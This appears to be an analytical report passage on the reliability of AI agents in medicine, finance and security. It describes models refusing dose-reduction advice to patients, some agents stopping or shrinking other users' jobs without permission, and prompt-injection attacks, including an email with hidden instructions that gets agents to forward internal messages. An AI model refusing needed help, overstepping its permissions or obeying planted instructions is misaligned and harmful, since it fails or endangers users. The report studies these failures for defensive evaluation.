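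Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was safer than no care. But no care is a weak comparison, because these patients already had a family doctor who would have done something.

The rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of injury. The grading program also often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the rule that all three doctors must agree keeps some serious errors out of the severe category.

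### Why omissions go unnoticed

A reviewer can see a wrong drug in a plan and question it. If the plan leaves out a blood test, however, every line may still be correct. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". The reviewer will notice the gap only by working out independently what the plan should contain, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

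Caution can also lead models to leave out advice a patient needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 invented scenarios, most of which involve a conflict between good medical advice and a model's safety training. In one, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days' supply left, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away.

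Claude Opus refused to give this patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the same question, it gave a schedule all five times. Gringras's own reference answer partly supports the refusal, because it treats ten days as too short for a safe reduction. But the pattern extended beyond this case. In a closer check of some of the paired scenarios, models were about 13 percentage points less likely to give a critical step to a patient than to a doctor when that step conflicted with the models' safety training.

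GPT-5.2 returned a blank answer to a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached a limit on output length, a setting unrelated to medical judgment.

AI judges can miss omissions too. Gringras had Gemini 3 Flash score the answers for harm from omission, from 0 (no harm) to 4. A more detailed evaluation had found such harm in 551 answers, but Gemini gave 477 of them (87%) a 0. Two physicians who scored 100 answers with the same instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the instructions. Under them, a refusal scores no worse than 1 if it refers the user to help they can act on, so even a better judge, human or AI, would make the same mistake.

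The 87% figure relies on a detailed evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus was also one of the models tested, so some of the 477 answers may have been harmless. Gringras also chose scenarios that had made several models overcautious in earlier trials, so the results can't show how often patients encounter this problem.

AI judges do better when someone has already written down what a good answer contains. Wu and colleagues' grading program compared each plan with a list of rated steps for that case, and it agreed with physicians at least as closely as physicians agreed with one another. But making those lists for 100 cases took 29 doctors and thousands of ratings, which no hospital could do for every patient. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes panels of AI judges as a cheaper substitute for physicians' ratings, though every judge on a poorly instructed panel could still miss the same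 omission.

A second model can catch some of the gaps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, scores improved by 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed the work of another company's model than when it reviewed its own. This fits the earlier arithmetic of layered checks, in which a second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. The final reviewer also had to be a strong model, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

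### Doctors with an AI assistant

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US generalist doctors. Each wrote plans for six of the 100 cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans in the same way as the AI systems' answers:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

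Precision is the share of recommended steps that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate steps that the plan included. Both weight each step by the harm at stake, with 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case has four appropriate steps, two with a weight of 1, one of 8 and one of 24. A plan that omits only the step with a weight of 24 includes three of the four steps, but its recall is 10/34, or 29%. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100% and its score is 0.45.

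The doctors scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Some didn't use the assistant, GPT-5.4. Those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have scored higher than either the plans or the suggestions alone, so the doctors and GPT-5.4 must each have thought of things the other missed.

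In the dermatology experiment described earlier, some physicians abandoned correct answers because an AI tool disagreed. Here the doctors' main error was ignoring good advice. Warning doctors about automation bias might reduce the first error but increase the second.

The public may have similar trouble using good advice. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which AI models identified medical conditions 95% of the time on their own, but people who consulted them did no better than people who didn't.

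The trial supports giving generalists an AI assistant for written consultations, but it is weaker evidence for replacing them. A more complete written plan scores higher, and a doctor may intend to explain warning signs to a patient without writing that down. The doctors were volunteers working on paper cases, with no patient to examine or question. The comparison also doesn't show how many severe errors each side would make, because it uses an overall score.

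### Diagnosis in a simulation

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works more like an agent, because it decides what to find out next. It starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests while several AI "doctors" debate the diagnosis and weigh the cost of each test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a study in *Science* on 22 October, reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

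The first comparison used 304 cases, and doctors without references got only 22% right, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. This comparison also favors the AI, because a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of doctors. The emergency cases are a fairer test of ordinary work, and the AI's lead there was smaller but still large, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

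A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a clinic. Patients may forget a symptom, refuse a scan or not come back for the result. Laboratories lose samples, and a patient can get worse while the doctor waits. Medical journals also select cases that are interesting and have a known answer. Many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong, and the main risk to them may be an unnecessary test or treatment.

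Diagnostic accuracy is also a poor measure of how serious the errors are. An emergency doctor who can't name a patient's illness may still recognise that it is dangerous and admit the patient. A system that names the illness correctly in 80% of cases could be less safe than that doctor if the remaining 20% include heart attacks that it mistakes for indigestion. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

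Other researchers have tested AI in conditions closer to real care. In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from the hospital's own emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which the model correctly suspected that lupus was causing a patient's heart inflammation. The patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect them. Microsoft has now begun a study with patients at the same hospital. Until that study or a similar trial produces results, there is strong evidence that AI can diagnose better than generalists from written information, but little evidence that patients would be healthier as a result.

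### Utah's automated refills

The best-known test of a medical agent that takes actions is a prescription service in Utah. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah waived that requirement, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

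The service covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient applies online and sends a photograph of the old label. The system checks for drug interactions and other warning signs, then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a clinician. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that patients pay $4. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, which rules out some of the most dangerous errors.

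The state also planned to give the AI independence in stages. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. The AI may renew drugs in a class without this authorisation only after physicians have reviewed 250 of its decisions in that class.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which consists of eight doctors and three physician assistants, learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April the board called on the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone should check for side effects, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who skip that assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

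The argument is that the AI may correctly find that a patient has a valid prescription for a blood pressure tablet and takes nothing that interacts with it, yet fail to ask for the kidney test that a doctor would have ordered. It is less clear how often busy doctors also omit such tests. A doctor who approves 40 refills between appointments may check less than the software does. The board described what a refill should involve, but a fair comparison would need to measure the care patients usually get.

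The board's complaint about process is harder to answer. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, was overseeing the programme. Doctors were still reviewing every refill, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. When the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. A clinician had to authorise each request and could correct these errors before the patient got the drug. Outside testers found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements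 of them for later phases.

Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. By October it also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### What a clean record can show

The lack of reported serious incidents is reassuring only if the AI has handled many renewals. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has completed 600 and that none of them harmed anyone. If the true rate of harm were one in 200, the chance of seeing 600 harmless renewals in a row would be:

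(199/200)^600 ≈ 5%

The record would therefore be good evidence against rates above about one in 200, or 5,000 harmed patients per million renewals, but not against lower ones. At a rate of one in 2,000, or 500 harmed patients per million, there would still be about a 74% chance that all 600 renewals were harmless. Likewise, even if physicians found no errors in the 250 reviews for each class of drug, the true error rate could be as high as one in 84.

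The evidence is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic. Where a doctor authorised the renewal, a good result is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. The state was also relying on reports from Doctronic and the public. These are likely to reveal a violent allergic reaction but not a dose that has slowly become too high, because a patient who develops kidney damage a year later may never connect it with a refill.

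Before the launch, Doctronic found that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99% of cases, a result that impressed the state, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But choosing a treatment is a different task from deciding whether to renew one. Even 99% agreement on renewals would prove little if doctors approved 99% of requests, because a program that approved everything would agree with them just as often and miss every patient who should not get the drug. The useful figure is the share of unsafe requests that the AI catches.

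### Patients who would otherwise go without

The strongest argument for the programme is that some people run out of medicine because they can't reach or afford a doctor. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists clinician shortages and cost among the barriers. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that not taking prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. That total covers every reason for missing medicine, including side effects and forgetfulness, and quicker refills would help with only some of them.

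An invented example shows how much access can matter. Suppose 10,000 patients need a renewal. Doctors see 8,000 of them in time and harm 0.5% of those through errors. The other 2,000 go without, which harms 2% of them. An agent is less accurate than the doctors and harms 0.8% of the patients it serves. All the harms are equally severe.

| Arrangement | Harmed by an error | Harmed by going without | Total |
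|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent for all 10,000 patients | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Agent replaces the doctors but reaches only 500 of the other 2,000 | 68 | 30 | 98 |
| Doctors for 8,000, agent for the other 2,000 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The agent makes errors 60% more often than the doctors, yet the total harm is the same if it reaches everyone. It does the most good when it serves only patients who would otherwise go without care, and the most harm when it replaces doctors for people who already had them and fails to reach the rest.

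The third row may describe Utah. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that patients must go online and photograph a label, which may exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology. The service also doesn't help someone who discovers at the pharmacy counter that a prescription has lapsed. If most of its customers have a smartphone and a regular doctor, it saves them time but prevents little of the harm that Pavelle described. Utah could check this by having Doctronic ask each patient how many days of medicine they have left and whether they have a doctor who could renew it.

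## Finance: do errors stay separate or strike together?

A prescription refilled without a kidney test harms one patient. An error in finance can also harm people who never dealt with the firm that made it, because firms share markets, payment systems and often the same AI models. A bank can budget for a thousand wrong payments spread over a year, but a thousand in one morning could overwhelm the staff who have to recover the money.

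### How accurate the tools are

Financial firms and their customers use AI for advice, for back-office work such as checking records, and for paying or trading. The accuracy figures are worst for advice. In September 2026 the UK company Saturn put 121 questions about subjects such as debt, pensions and tax to 18 models, five times each. About 57% of the answers were wrong or incomplete, and 88% were on complex questions (Chen, 2026, *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*). Free versions failed about 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the questions. One pension answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 could have led to a £17,500 tax charge.

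Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers and has pressed the UK regulator to oversee AI advice, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The 57% also combines false answers with incomplete ones, and a missing warning may cost the customer nothing.

Financial advice can cost investors money even when it contains no false statements. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. An investor could miss out on up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years, though fees erased much of the professional advisers' advantage. In simulations described by MIT Sloan, chatbots adjusted poorly to unemployment and let portfolios drift.

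In back-office work, models do well on self-contained questions but worse on whole tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max got 88% of 238 hard calculation questions right in AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*. On Finance Agent v2, a test of analysts' work, the best scores in August 2026 were 82% for general quantitative analysis, 50% for comparing similar companies and 34.5% for financial modelling, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. The test has no category for reconciliation (matching a company's ledger against its bank statements) or preparing credit files, so a bank would have to measure those itself.

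Agents can also give different answers on different runs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Small models nearly always gave the same answer but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. Leading models gave the same answer 50% to 96% of the time, so an auditor who reruns a decision may get a different result.

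Agents that pay or trade are harder to score, because a sensible trade can lose money. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the Princeton group's airline tests. In Alpha Arena, a live contest reviewed by Ren and colleagues, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Most lost money, and their stated confidence did not track their results. One short season is weak evidence about skill, but customers are already adopting trading agents. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

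### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Speed can make a single mistake ruinous. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty update to its conventional (non-AI) software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting, which switched the abandoned code back on. Knight had designed that code to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 the firm moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest the old code, so the server kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and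 Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

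The same weaknesses could ruin a firm that uses agents. The abandoned code was a latent condition, like the token with excessive permissions at PocketOS, and limits that only a person can enforce take effect too slowly. The comparison is imperfect because language models are slow. Wang and Saxena timed one open-source trading system at more than four minutes per decision. An agent that decided each trade itself could not make 4 million trades in 45 minutes, but it could write or switch on a conventional program that did. Cook (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warns in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that the rapid spread of AI-written code may strain security reviews.

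### A thousand agents and one mistake

Seven of Knight's servers worked correctly. An error in a widely used AI model could affect every firm that relies on it.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that pays one invoice a day, with a 1% chance of paying the wrong account. If the errors are independent, about ten payments go wrong on an average day, and the number is between four and 16 on about 96 days in 100. The chance that all 1,000 go wrong on the same day is 1 in 10^2000. If the agents are instead identical copies that get the same kind of invoice each day and always respond alike, all 1,000 payments go wrong on one day in 100 and none go wrong on the other 99.

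Both arrangements average ten errors a day, so the formula gives the same expected harm if each error costs the same. But the cost of an error can depend on how many others happen at once. Bank staff may be able to recall ten payments before the recipients empty their accounts, but probably not 1,000. Ten mistaken orders to sell a share will usually find buyers, while thousands can push the price down for everyone who owns it.

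Real agents fall between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for how much the average of many agents' behaviour varies:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Adding agents shrinks the term divided by N but doesn't change ρσ². The table applies the formula to agents with a 1% error rate and gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the share of agents that err typically strays from 1%.

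| Correlation | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 percentage points | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Having 100 times as many agents cuts the spread to a tenth if their errors are independent, but barely changes it if the errors have a correlation of only 0.1.

Copies of a model behave less alike when they receive different information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested 24 groups of nine identical agents, each group sharing two resources. When all nine agents saw the same number, 17 groups sent every request to one resource and finished six of eight jobs. When each agent saw a different number, the overall share of requests to that resource hardly changed, but nine groups split their requests well enough to finish all eight jobs.

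A model's developer can also create a shared fault. Ren and colleagues note that developers update the models they host, so a bank may not be running the version it tested. A bad update could reach many banks on the same day.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Firms could use models from several companies, but those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often.

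Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. With independent errors, fewer than one question should have defeated all nine models, but 51 did. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives the following number of effectively independent votes:

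9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people share errors too, but less. People often disagree on the questions used, and several of the models are old, so the figure for checking invoices could be quite different.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance of a shared mistake into two parts:

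chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second checkers miss. In the earlier example of layered checks, the agent erred in 1% of tasks and each of the two checks missed 10% of errors. Gorbett and colleagues, two of whom work at the bank Capital One, measured correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Those figures come from one method of reading the models' internal activity.

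| Correlation between the checks | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 task in 10,000 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 1 in 1,000 |

Pairing checkers from different model families helps a little in this example because both checkers are equally accurate. In the experiments, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A checker from another company can share fewer errors with the first, yet the pair can still accept more false claims if that checker makes more mistakes. A bank should therefore compare the checkers' error rates before considering which company made them.

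How much errors overlap also depends on the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test, but at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. The paper also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together, so a firm with three or more checkers has to test the whole group at once.

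### Copying other traders and reading the same news

Investors herd when they follow other investors instead of their own information. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated classic herding experiments with language models (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). The models relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had, but explicit instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd.

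That result is reassuring about copying, but agents that interpret the same news in the same way can still all sell at once without watching one another. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining trading was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the study covered only seven models and the 21 pairs share models, so the evidence for the link with capability is weaker than the significance tests suggest.

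The team then let copies of a single model trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, the price tracked the share's true value better as AI traders replaced ones who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors reached five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Agreement among the copies therefore improved pricing only when the information was accurate. Real investors rarely see such unanimous commentary, and real markets contain people and programs that would buy an underpriced share.

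Results from other simulations are less uniform. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI traders settled on the competitive price less reliably than markets of human traders, and that behaviour varied considerably between model families. Ren and colleagues call the evidence on herding mixed. None of the studies they reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to agents in a live market.

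### Separate agents with a shared budget

Agents can also cause trouble together without making the same mistake. Suppose four departments of a company share $1 million in cash, and each department's agent checks the balance and orders a $400,000 payment at the same moment. Every agent has followed its instructions, but together they have tried to spend $600,000 more than the company has.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested similar conflicts in 77 scenarios. They compared a single agent that served everyone to teams in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

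| Shared resource | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

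The causes varied. In the computing task, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading a message that would have changed the order.

Better rules fixed much of this. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95%, above the single agent. When the researchers reran failed group orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A company could impose a similar block on its payment agents, but competing traders have nobody to coordinate them. If a single agent served everyone, one misreading would affect every user.

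### Whether existing controls contain the risk

Central bankers see correlated AI trading as a possible risk. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). In May 2026 Cook listed more correlated trading among the possible risks, but also cited Hansen and Lee's experiments as a reason to expect fewer price bubbles. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

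Finance already has defences against fast, mistaken trading. US exchanges pause trading in a share after sharp price moves, brokers must block orders above preset limits, and banks can reverse some payments. These controls don't depend on why an order is wrong, so they should work whether an agent or a person placed it.

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic halts and loss limits outside the model stopped agents from causing or deepening crashes. The exchange's pause often failed to do this when many agents sold for the same reason. Limits worked when they stopped an agent from trading, but those that sold its holdings could set off further rounds of selling. Although the simulation is much simpler than a real market, it suggests that brokers shouldn't rely on exchanges to prevent such crashes.

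A rule requiring a control doesn't ensure that firms have it. The SEC's rule on automatic limits was already in force when Knight broke it. Firms also have a general duty to supervise their agents, but that doesn't guarantee they can shut one off. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

Halts and limits don't stop slow errors, because no price moves sharply enough to trigger them. If most chatbots recommend overly cautious portfolios, millions of savers could earn lower returns for decades and no alarm would sound. Lending has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues describe simulations in which every credit agent passed its own fairness check, yet the agents together disadvantaged one group. Regulators would have to compare decisions across lenders to detect this.

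### No market disturbance traced to agents so far

None of these regulators or researchers has traced a market disturbance to AI agents. The main cases are an accident with older software, a contest and a test.

| | What the software could do | What went wrong | Who noticed | Cost | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 (conventional software) | Send orders to exchanges | Kept trading after filling customers' orders | Senior staff, when the market opened | Over $460 million | No, Knight bore the loss |
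| Alpha Arena | Trade with real money | Most of the six models lost money | The contest recorded every result | Part of the stakes | No |
| Saturn's pension question, 2026 | Answer questions only | Advice that could have triggered a tax charge | Saturn | None, because it was a test | Not needed |

The lack of any market disturbance traced to AI agents is weak evidence that they are safe, because investigators would struggle to recognise one. Ren and colleagues note that trading records show what an agent ordered but not why. If brokers also recorded the model and version behind each order, a regulator investigating a sudden fall in prices could see whether agents running on the same model had all sold at once.

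## Security: does a low average error rate help against an attacker?

Agents that share a model may all misread the same news by accident, and an attacker will look for inputs that cause such shared errors. An error rate averaged over ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker.

Suppose an attack on an agent works 1% of the time. If an attacker can try it 100 times independently, the chance of at least one success is:

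1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 500 tries, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is over 99%. The attacker needs only one success in k attempts, which pass@k measures, while the agent's owner needs the agent to resist all k, as in pass^k.

Even an honest customer can benefit from asking an agent the same thing repeatedly. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three out of five identical attempts. A customer who could ask three times would have about a 94% chance of getting the refund. The Princeton researchers therefore want security standards to cover unreliable behaviour as well as attacks. Kumar and colleagues' registry supports their position, since it includes 92 failures that involved no attacker.

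### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's planted text as one stream of words, and it can't always tell whose instructions to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarize the inbox reads the hidden text and may comply. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and at a 1% success rate, about ten agents would forward the messages.

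Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is at risk. An owner can remove one of those abilities, for example by letting the agent draft emails but not send them.

Anthropic has published attack rates for its browser agents since 2025. The table shows the share of attacks that worked without added safeguards.

| Agent | Test | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases | 23.6% |
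| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | An attacker that adapts, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Professional testers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.6% |

The first figure comes from Willison (2025) and the third from VentureBeat. The tests differ too much to form a single trend. Opus 4.8 faced different attackers than Opus 4.5 did, so the jump in May 2026 doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was worse. The September test was probably easier for newer models, because its attacks came from tests against the older Opus 4.7.

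The rates with safeguards have fallen more clearly. In late 2025, Anthropic reported 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and warned that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". In September 2026, none of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 worked with the strongest safeguards on. If those attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.3% could produce that result. But the ten attempts in each environment were probably alike, and counting each environment only once raises the limit to 2.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

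OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol has 97.13% resistance to instructions hidden in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Tests by outsiders

The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. It built a benchmark from 1,804 of their attacks, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic published these results in September.

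| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's standard filters, and the other companies' models may not have had similar protection.

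When Anthropic released Opus 5, its attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. By September the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test, which now also included Anthropic's filters. An employer who chose Opus 5 for its 2.0% rate would have seen that figure more than double with no announced change to the model.

Tests of finished products have found more weaknesses. University of Washington researchers examined seven AI browsers in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an injection on one web page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in commercial use, only 11 of which withstood a single hostile document. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*,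 a newer test built around office work, includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has achieved this, but it sells security services, so it has a reason to look for alarming results.

### Attackers who learn

The 63% calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test.

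| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have worked. The actual rate was lower probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others, and repeating a failed attack in those does little to raise the chance of success.

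But attackers can also improve. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then made a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts per scenario. The last column shows the results with a safeguard that inspects what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
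|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and much less safe against the second. An attack rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the agent. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real life, where attackers seldom know the agent's exact set-up and repeated attempts may expose them. That argument is reasonable for most criminals, but weaker for a well-funded group that can buy the same product and practise on it.

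Much of Fable 5.1's weakness came from one of Anthropic's safeguards, a filter against hacking that sends suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. Still, the filter illustrates Perrow's warning that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail.

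Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. If future attacks resembled those 6,000, this record would be good evidence that fewer than about one in 2,000 would succeed. That estimate could be worthless against a more skilled attacker. Willison accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against using agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. The measured rates support that advice. OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

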